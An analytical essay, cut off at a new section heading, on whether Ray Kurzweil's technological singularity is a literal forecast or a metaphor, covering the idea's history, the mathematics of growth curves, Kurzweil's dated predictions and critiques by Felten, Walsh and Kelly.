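# Kurzweil's singularity: literal forecast or metaphor for social change

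## Where the word "singularity" comes from and what Kurzweil means by it

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life beyond recognition. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early systems for text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis, and later joined Google as a researcher. Since 1990 he has written several books about the future of computing and its effects on people.

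*The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ends with machines more intelligent than humans. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil admitted that he had found it hard to see past that point when he wrote the book. The essay is named after his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress at an exponentially rising rate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he had already predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody could tell it from a person in a text conversation. He put the singularity itself at 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

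Kurzweil ties his 2029 prediction to something close to an actual test, which a machine could pass only if it had mastered language and common sense. He has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. They wrote the rules together, and Kurzweil calls them much harder than those of other versions. His 2045 prediction is less precisely defined. In the question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected the nonbiological intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In 2024 he wrote instead that people would connect their brains to the cloud and so extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. The date has stayed the same for two decades, but the quantity he attaches to it has changed from a total for machine intelligence to a multiplier for human minds.

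### From von Neumann to Vinge

Kurzweil did not coin the word. Its use in this sense traces back to the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann, though only through a secondhand account. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as we know it could not continue.

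Ulam's account of the remark is one sentence of paraphrase, with no date and no mention of thinking machines. "Gives the appearance of approaching" describes how things look, and Ulam does not record whether von Neumann believed the appearance. On the next page, Ulam describes his friend's habit of making "illuminating, often ironical, comments" on history in a mathematician's language, so the remark may have been half a joke, though nobody can settle that now.

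Kurzweil relies heavily on the sentence. He quotes it in the 2001 essay and again in the opening chapter of the 2005 book, the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). Both times he presents it as von Neumann's own words and omits the phrase about changes in the mode of human life. He finds two ideas in it, that progress is exponential and that exponential growth turns explosive after a slow start. Ulam wrote only that progress was "ever accelerating", which is true of many curves besides exponentials. As the arithmetic below shows, an exponential never reaches a singularity.

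The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, in a passage that Vinge (1993) reprints in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess about the hardware has held up much better. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) predicted that the first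 such machine would most likely run on "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Good's phrase was "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. He first used it on a panel in 1982, and then in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts the piece in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist, because he thought nobody could write a believable story set more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

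Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge turned the complaint into a forecast. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date mostly on its steady improvement. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent three decades promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

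He also described how his forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. Computers would be powerful, but there would be no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

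Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which in his view still concerned ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Other writers kept the word but dropped the superhuman machine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. That definition does not involve a greater-than-human mind. Two meanings were therefore in circulation by 1989, six years after *Omni*, and the looser one was close to the glut that Vinge would distinguish from the singularity in 1993.

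### Division by zero, black holes and growth curves

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give infinite density and the known laws break down. Around the centre is the event horizon, where density is finite. Nothing inside this boundary can escape, including light, so an outside observer cannot see past it.

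Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, argues that the technological term comes from black holes rather than from mathematics. That fits Vinge, who explicitly referred to black holes, but it fits Ulam poorly. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, and his phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves far more wildly than 1/x does near zero.

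Whether a growth curve has a mathematical singularity depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. An example is the equation dx/dt = c·x^p, where x is the size of the growing quantity, t is time in years, c is a constant and p sets the strength of the feedback. In this example, c is 0.1 and x starts at 1.

With p = 1, growth is proportional to size. The solution is the exponential e^(0.1t), which reaches about 2.7 after ten years and doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the equation holds. Its value becomes very large but never infinite.

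With p = 2, growth is proportional to the square of size, and the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5, and the third 1.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years, and at year 10 the formula divides by zero. This is hyperbolic growth, and it has a true singularity at a specific time. Any p above 1 produces a singularity. From the same starting size, it comes at year 1/(c(p − 1)), which is year 20 for p = 1.5 and year 100 for p = 1.1.

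Two other growth curves often come up in arguments about Kurzweil. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, while in logistic growth, or an S-curve, the growth rate falls as x nears a ceiling. The table shows all four curves with the same starting point and initial constant. The double exponential's rate rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ten years, and the S-curve's ceiling is 10.

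| Year | S-curve | Exponential (p = 1) | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.4 | about 600 | no value |
| 50 | 9.4 | 148 | about 10^64 | no value |

At year five, someone with slightly noisy data could not tell the first three apart. By year fifty, the double exponential exceeds any practically meaningful quantity but is still finite.

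### What Kurzweil disclaims and what he keeps

Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential. In his 2001 essay, he writes that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing. He also writes that the time between paradigm shifts, his term for the replacement of one technical approach by another, halves every decade. This produces exponential growth, and even if the growth rate also increases exponentially, as he proposes, the curve does not reach infinity at any date. If the time between shifts instead halved with every shift, the intervals would add up to a finite total, so the curve would reach infinity at a specific date, as a hyperbola does.

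Critics who mock Kurzweil for predicting infinite growth are attacking a claim he has denied since 2001. In an essay that year, he wrote that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. The same essay defines the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He reconciles the two statements by explaining that the break exists for people with today's brains, who see a nearly vertical line. The 2005 chapter in the Kurzweil Library also describes finite growth that looks like a rupture, and specifies that this is the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity".

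The writer Kevin Kelly raised a harder objection, that no point on an exponential curve is special. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". But he argued that equal doublings can have very unequal consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The same three doublings ten years later, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, were far more transformative.

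That is a fair reply, but if the curve has no corner, its shape can't supply a date. A date has to come from a threshold that someone picks, such as a billion times all human intelligence, plus a claim about what happens to human life when the curve crosses it. That claim could be wrong even if the curve held exactly. Kurzweil is inconsistent on the point. In 2005 he wrote of a "knee of the curve" and called the singularity a period. In 2024 he called it an event and said society was entering the "sharply steepening part" of the exponential in the early 2020s, although by his own account in 2006 an exponential has no such part.

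In the 2024 book, Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor, but he means his prediction as a forecast. On the first page, he notes that the term comes from mathematics and physics, then writes, "I use the term as a metaphor," which seems to support the metaphorical reading. He explains that rates of change will not become infinite, and that he chose the image because it captures our inability to comprehend so radical a shift with our current intelligence. On the next page, he writes that long-term trends put the singularity at around 2045.

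The singularity is a weaker image of the incomprehensible for Kurzweil than for Vinge, who describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil prefers to compare it to a black hole's event horizon rather than its infinite centre. He argues that we can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, just as physicists can infer what lies inside an event horizon. In 2024 he added that people will enhance their own cognition quickly enough to adapt. On that account, only the unenhanced would see a rupture, because those who merge with the technology would keep up.

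Eden breaks the concept into three parts. Acceleration is faster and faster growth in some quantity, such as computations per dollar or economic output, or a series of milestones that arrive closer and closer together. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores no longer apply. Discontinuity is a turning point past which we can neither foresee nor understand events. He claims that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes all three, but that the accounts differ on whether machines or enhanced humans will become superintelligent. Kurzweil expects it to be enhanced humans.

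The scheme is useful mainly for showing which elements each thinker leaves out. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, although Eden treats it as the canonical definition. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need not matter more than earlier ones. Kurzweil asserts acceleration and superintelligence without reservation, but discontinuity only as a matter of perspective.

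The word "singularity" covers three separate claims, of which the second and third are the ones to compare. The first is that some rate of progress will literally become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil disclaims this, and his curve could not produce it. The second, the literal reading, is that technology will transform human life at a time we can estimate from existing trends, which Kurzweil puts around 2045. This claim depends on the trends, the threshold and the dates. The third, the metaphorical reading, is that change is outpacing people's ability to understand or control it, and that "singularity" is a vivid name for the experience. This claim implies no date and requires no particular curve, but it can still be wrong, because people and institutions may be keeping up.

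## The case for a literal forecast: the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a trend he takes from his law of accelerating returns. He offers the law as an explanation of why technology speeds up, and a trend with a known cause is safer to extend than one that merely fits the data.

### Tools that make better tools

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, starts with biology, arguing that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which speed up the next stage. His main example is DNA. The first cells took billions of years to appear, but DNA gave living things a lasting record of their design, so later changes could build on earlier ones. The major animal body plans then took tens of millions of years to emerge, humanoids a few million, and Homo sapiens a few hundred thousand.

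In his view, technology continues the same process. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to develop and spread. A thousand years ago, a major new technique took about a century, while mobile phones and the web took only a few years. Computing shows the feedback most clearly, because better computers speed up the development of the next ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now design them on computers that fill in much of the detail, and automated factories build them.

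Kurzweil calls the thing that accumulates "order", meaning information that fits a purpose. In biology the purpose is survival, and in a program that picks shares it is profit. A bigger data file need not contain more order, and a simple theory can contain more than a complicated one. The definition is sensible, but Kurzweil gives no unit for order, so nobody can check whether it grows exponentially. He can measure its effects, such as the speed and price of computers. He calls these the "returns" of the process, and his whole quantitative case depends on them.

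No single technology improves exponentially for long, because each follows an S-curve. As progress levels off, pressure builds for a replacement, which has usually found a small market already, and research money moves to it. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could get no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors were already well established in portable radios. The new technology then starts its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth.

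Kurzweil counts five such approaches in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. In 2001 he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines and found that it grew across all five approaches. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

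This gives him a good answer to people who think he has merely extended Moore's law. Randy Isaac of IBM had suggested that Moore's law was only a set of industry expectations and goals, which would make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kurzweil replied that the growth goes back to the census machines, when no industry had such a target. But the history doesn't show that a new technology will always arrive in time to replace the old one. Computing has made only four such transitions, and the law doesn't specify how long the fifth should take. Transistors worked because of facts about semiconductors that no theory of evolution could have guaranteed. Measurements can show whether the price of computing has followed his curve since 2001.

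In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil argues that the overall power of information technology rises smoothly, even though particular inventions can't be foreseen and companies and designs come and go unpredictably. He compares technology to a gas, whose pressure can be predicted even though the path of a single molecule can't. The comparison holds only in part, because gas molecules move almost independently of each other and their individual variations cancel out. Chip makers buy from the same few suppliers, depend on the same physics and copy each other, so a single obstacle can delay them all at once.

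### Why the growth need not run out

Exponential growth in nature usually stops when resources run short. Kurzweil's own example is the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until they lacked food and space. But he argues that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is its own accumulated order, since every stage leaves better tools for the next. The other is the disorder around it, which supplies new variations through mutations and changing environments in biology, and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology.

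In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also considers the physical limits of computing, citing MIT professor Seth Lloyd, who calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Kurzweil thinks 10^42 is possible without much heat if engineers use reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. His date for the singularity requires about 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000, which is sixteen orders of magnitude less than he thinks a kilogram could do.

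This is a sufficient answer about physics for the 2045 forecast. But the rabbits ran out of grass long before they reached any limit set by physics, and computing could likewise run short of electricity, factories or engineers. At a 2005 talk in San Francisco, which the Long Now Foundation summarises in *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Kurzweil answered questions about resources by predicting that nanotechnology would raise efficiency so much that shortages would disappear, so his defence relies on another forecast.

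### The 2001 model

Kurzweil also put the feedback into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and t time. He makes two assumptions:

- V = C1·W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = C2·V, so people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, where C1 and C2 are constants. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, and the solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), where W0 is the starting amount. V grows at the same exponential rate.

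A constant growth rate didn't fit his data, in which the doubling time had fallen from three years to one. So he added spending on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, as N = C3·e^(C4·t). The second assumption becomes dW/dt = C2·N·V, which gives

dW/dt = C1·C2·C3·e^(C4·t)·W.

The growth rate of knowledge now rises in proportion to spending rather than staying constant, and the solution is W = W0·exp[(C1·C2·C3/C4)·e^(C4·t)]. This is a double exponential because the exponent is an exponential.

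The essay's final formula is V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, but with t squared in the exponent, the growth rate rises only linearly. The curve outgrows any ordinary exponential but grows far more slowly than a double exponential. The essay's equations do lead to a double exponential. The error is only in their solution, which Kurzweil printed correctly in the appendix to the 2005 book.

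He considers it conservative to assume that V is proportional to W, because innovations multiply each other's effects. Faster circuits, better wiring on the chip and better processor designs each increase the gains from the others. In the book he therefore considers stronger feedback. He rejects growth in proportion to W², which is hyperbolic, because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge and because a double exponential fits the data. He prefers dW/dt = W + W·ln W. The second term represents a network effect in which each of n users gains in proportion to log n, so together they gain in proportion to n·log n. This equation also yields a double exponential.

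Kurzweil now has two explanations for one curve, a growing budget and a growing network, and the curve can't show which, if either, is right. He chose the strength of the feedback partly because it reproduced the growth he had already plotted, so the fit supports his theory less than it would if he had measured the feedback separately.

### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

The dates come from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines. It puts the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys at 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). That gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The doubling time on this curve falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over two years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and nine months by 2040.

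He then needs the capacity of a human brain, which he estimated in 2001 at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The brains of ten billion people would total 2 × 10^26. The third column below shows when his formula reaches each level, and the years match those in his essay. The last column assumes instead that computing after 2000 keeps doubling every 1.2 years, the rate in that year.

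| What the money buys | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Growth rate fixed at its 2000 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2027 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037 | 2047 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 | 2067 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059 | 2087 |

Kurzweil says that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly matter, and on his curve he is right. In the book he halved the estimate to 10^16, and the dates of 2023, 2037 and 2049 stayed the same. Even his figure for simulating every neuron in detail, 10^19, which is a thousand times higher, moves the first date only to 2031. But without the acceleration of growth, the first date slips by four years and the third by eighteen, so someone could accept 2029 on ordinary exponential growth and still have no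 reason to accept 2045.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast also depends on software. He calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and human-level machines by the end of that decade. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he links the 2029 date directly to this project, which he expected to be complete by then. In a letter to *Commentary*, he called it "conservative" to expect the principles of human intelligence within a quarter of a century.

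The software argument is much looser than the hardware argument. The forecasting project AI Impacts reviewed the book's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that Kurzweil shows software developing fast in some sense, but doesn't measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware. Even if brain scans get twice as sharp every year, we can't work out from that how many doublings it would take to get from a sharp picture of the brain to an understanding of it. The 2001 essay also mentions another route, training large neural networks to understand language and then letting them read all the world's literature. Today's language models owe far more to that idea than to brain scans, so Kurzweil could be right about 2029 even though the argument he relied on most was wrong.

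Kurzweil explains the 2045 date in a short passage of his 2005 book. He writes that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. At that price, each year's new machines will provide at least 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains. He doesn't count this as the singularity, because it is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and $1 trillion will buy 10^35. He sets the date at 2045 because that is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

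Kurzweil does not explain in the passage why a billion is the right multiple. AI Impacts saw no reason why machines equal to all of humanity would not transform life in the early 2030s if machines a billion times stronger would do so in the 2040s. It suggested that the larger multiple made more sense as a way to set the latest possible date. It also pointed out that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with all living brains, when he should count all the computers in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

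The book's date of 2045 also doesn't match its own calculations. Its appendix projects that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2049, and the fitted formula gives only about 2.4 × 10^24 for 2045, roughly a fortieth of that amount. Four years is a small error in a forecast made forty years ahead, but it confirms that 2045 is a judgement supported by some calculation. Kurzweil's method has not changed since. The NZ Herald describes him with a chart of computing power per dollar over 85 years, and he took its rising line to show that the singularity was only 20 years away.

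### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil makes a separate claim about technological progress in general, not just computing power. He wrote in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of that time. He assumes that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, the rate t years later is 2^(t/10). Integrating this over a hundred years gives (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

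The higher figure probably comes from counting in steps. If every year in a decade counts at the rate reached in the decade's last year, the ten decades contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, for a total of 20,460. The same shortcut gives his figure of only 25 years for a century's worth of progress, where the exact sum gives 30. It also gives the figures from his San Francisco talk, 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. The difference matters little. Kurzweil adds that the doubling is itself getting faster, which would raise the total. On either count, the century has about a thousand times as much progress as the one before, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

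The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten attacked the premise in 2002 in *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He took "progress" to mean something like the advance of human knowledge, understanding or well-being. If the rate of progress has always doubled every ten years, growing by about 7% a year, the last decade contains as much progress as all the time before it. Humans would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992, and Felten concluded that Kurzweil "must be wildly wrong".

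Kurzweil can answer this version of the objection, because he doesn't claim that the rate of progress has always doubled every decade. He says a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years around 2000, which is a speed-up of perhaps fiftyfold. Doubling every decade over that millennium would have produced a factor of about 10^30. If the rate doubled much more slowly in the past, earlier centuries account for far more of the total progress than Felten allowed.

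The same objection is harder for Kurzweil to answer when applied to the years since 2000. In his 2005 questions and answers, he estimated that the whole twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. He predicted that the world would make that much progress again between 2000 and 2014, and once more by 2021. The twentieth century brought antibiotics, air travel, nuclear power, the computer and, for most households in rich countries, electric light. Smartphones and cheap gene sequencing are impressive, but the first fourteen years of this century didn't match all that by any usual measure of progress.

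Kurzweil doesn't appear to have answered Felten directly, but he did derive the 20,000 years from the rate of paradigm shifts, in a debate with the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos published in MIT Technology Review as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. If "progress" counts how often one technical approach replaces another, Felten's comparison loses most of its absurdity, but also most of its interest. A thousand times as many replacements would transform human life a thousand times as much only if each mattered as much as the ones before, and Kurzweil gives no argument that they do. He reprinted the claim unchanged in *celebrating* (2020), a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary.

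### Does more intelligence keep paying off?

Felten returned to the subject in 2018 with a better argument, which concerns the feedback itself and so applies both to Kurzweil's model and to Good's intelligence explosion. In a post for Princeton CITP, he looked at computer chess from the 1980s onwards. The programs' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but their playing strength rose in a nearly straight line on the Elo scale. On that scale, a player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time.

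Felten then asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. Each new machine would be better at design, but its design ability would be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, intelligence would have grown roughly like T·log T, only slightly faster than linear growth, so there would be no intelligence explosion. The table compares his assumption with those Kurzweil considered, where W is knowledge or intelligence.

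| Growth of W is proportional to | Resulting curve |
|---|---|
| log W (Felten's chess analogy) | close to a straight line |
| W (Kurzweil's first model) | exponential |
| W times exponentially growing spending | double exponential |
| W + W·ln W (Kurzweil's network effect) | double exponential |
| W² | infinite at a finite date |

The argument therefore depends on how much greater intelligence speeds up the creation of still greater intelligence, which nobody has measured. Felten admits that we can't know whether machine design resembles chess, but he finds the resemblance very plausible and thinks that believers in the intelligence explosion have the burden of showing otherwise.

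Chess is weaker evidence than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in odds. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence looks linear on a logarithmic scale. He is arguing against believers in the singularity, but the point counts equally against Felten. Neither Elo points nor odds can be converted into skill at designing machines.

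Kurzweil's own figures are better evidence for diminishing returns. In his model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending on computing. By his account, the doubling time fell from three years early in the twentieth century to one year at the end, so the growth rate tripled, and spending should have tripled too. But he puts spending in 2005 at more than $100 billion a year, and the world of 1910 was certainly not spending $30 billion a year on calculating machines. Spending therefore rose vastly more than threefold, while the growth rate only tripled. Kurzweil also expected spending to increase tenfold between 2005 and 2030. In his equations, that would cut the doubling time from a year to about five weeks, but his fitted curve puts it at ten months.

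Kurzweil could repair the model by making the growth rate depend on a small power of spending. Growth would still be doubly exponential, though much slower, as long as spending grew exponentially. He expects it to, because better technology enlarges the economy that pays for it. But spending can't outgrow the whole economy forever, and if it levelled off, the model would predict only ordinary exponential growth. The diminishing returns Felten describes, in which intelligence itself becomes less effective, would slow growth further.

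Felten also points out that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner rich, and he estimates that computing has improved about ten-billion-fold without changing the basic nature of human life. Kurzweil's reply to Kevin Kelly, that equal doublings can have very unequal consequences, applies here too. But Kurzweil concedes something to the other side in the 2005 book, where he writes that if the internet doubles in size, its value to him rises but does not double. He still arrives at rapid growth by adding up the gains of more and more users.

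Walsh's remaining arguments are about whether machines could improve themselves quickly. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he says that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Kurzweil would agree that speed is not enough, and he relies at least as much on copying. His team spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, after which anyone could download the trained patterns in seconds. He concludes that a machine at the human level will "necessarily soar past it". Copying gives machines a large advantage over people, who must each learn French from the beginning. But it spreads a skill that already exists, and Walsh is asking where the next improvement comes from.

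In Walsh's view, believers confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision by 2016, but the programs had not improved deep learning itself. People had done that slowly, mostly by using more data and bigger networks. Humans are no better at improving themselves, since average IQ scores have risen only gradually over a century. Kurzweil answers that machines, unlike people, will have access to their own design. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, whose first project would be to make themselves more intelligent still. The thought experiment starts after the thousandfold improvement, which is the step Walsh doubts. But Walsh's evidence describes the systems of 2016 and doesn't settle what later ones can do.

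Walsh also shows that endless self-improvement need not lead far. Suppose a system adds half of its original intelligence in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. It improves forever, but its intelligence never quite doubles. Kurzweil's S-curves are meant for this case, because when one method's gains shrink, another method replaces it. Walsh can reply that the problems may get harder faster than the methods get better, and he cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that research on the brain slows down as it goes deeper. Some problems also need so many steps that exponentially faster computers would barely help, and some can't be solved by any computer, however fast. Walsh allows that programs often get by with good approximations, and that human intelligence need not be near the limit.

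Even so, he and Kurzweil give similar dates. Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, or between 2046 and 2056. He thinks people may have to program much of that intelligence themselves, "painfully", and that the effects on the economy and society may be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists predict.

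## The case for a metaphor: change too fast for people to follow or manage

People who treat the singularity as a metaphor keep the idea of upheaval but drop the predicted date, which is the reverse of Walsh's position. They disagree about what the metaphor stands for. Kevin Kelly thinks it describes an illusion about the future. Other writers apply it to industrialisation, or to a society that can't keep up with its own technology. Several critics consider it religion in technical language.

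The metaphorical readings need better support than the objection that the literal one seems to lead to nonsense, which is why some readers give up on it. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess writes that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, "quickly veers into the absurd". He is referring to Kurzweil's expectation that the twentieth century's progress would be repeated in fourteen years, then in seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they never add up to a finite total.

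### Is the singularity always near?

Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made his case in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He reposted it twenty years later with a preface calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion". The illusion comes from how people chart growth. If something doubles every year, it was about a thousandth of its present size ten years ago, so on an ordinary chart the past looks flat and the present looks nearly vertical. On a chart extended by ten years, the part that looks steep today would look flat, and the new steep part would be at the right-hand edge.

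Kelly applied the same argument to Kurzweil's milestone chart, which plots major events in natural and human history against the time to the next such event. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it put the singularity at the present day. Kelly concluded that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have put the singularity in 1800.

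Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", and he was right. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and the time axis counts years before the present. Equal steps lead from a thousand years ago to a hundred, then ten, then one, and never reach zero. A straight line falling across such a chart means that events crowd together without limit as they approach the present, whatever date is chosen as the present. Moving that date from 2000 to 1800 would hardly shift any event more than a few thousand years old. Kurzweil accepts extending a straight line only when time is on an ordinary scale and there are technologies that can sustain the growth. By that rule, the milestone chart can't be used to predict a date, and he says its only purpose is to show that paradigm shifts have come faster and faster.

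Kelly wrongly treats all accelerating curves as alike. Every point on an exponential does look the same, but on a hyperbola the doubling times shrink, so an observer in 1800 could in principle have measured them and worked out when they would reach zero. Kurzweil's double exponential lies in between, because its doubling time falls only gradually.

Suppose people can foresee the effects of a tenfold improvement in computing but nothing beyond it. On an ordinary exponential, the limit of foresight always stays the same number of years away, which is what Kelly means when he calls the singularity a "traveling mirage". On the curve that Kurzweil fitted to computing prices, the limit gets closer. It would have been about 13 years away in 1900 and 4 years away in 2000, and it would be less than two and a half years away in 2040.

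Kurzweil replies to Kelly that equal doublings can have unequal effects, and he has a better example of this than the Arpanet. By his estimate, a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information separate humans from their primate ancestors. Those small changes gave people a larger brain and a more useful thumb, and only people went on to create technology. A smooth change can therefore cross a threshold with enormous consequences. This answers Kelly's suggestion that nothing special can happen on a smooth curve, but not his point that we can't tell from the curve where the threshold lies.

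Kelly has since accepted most of that. When he republished the argument on Substack, a reader objected that a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, doesn't depend on the rate of change, because the rules change even when the temperature falls steadily. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused the two ideas, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now".

Kelly considers another argument more important, and Kurzweil's reply doesn't address it. He says people inside a great transition can't perceive it, because they will only have the concepts to recognise it once it is over. He imagines a man at a campfire 100,000 years ago who announces that everyone is talking, and whose friends ask whether he has been drinking. Kurzweil's favourite image, the event horizon, suits this argument well, because according to standard physics, someone falling into a large enough black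 hole would notice nothing when crossing it.

Kelly's claim is false as a general rule, though, because people can notice a transformation without knowing how it will end. The first speakers of language may not have noticed it developing, but Friedrich Engels described how factories were changing Manchester in the 1840s, while the change was under way.

### A singularity in the past

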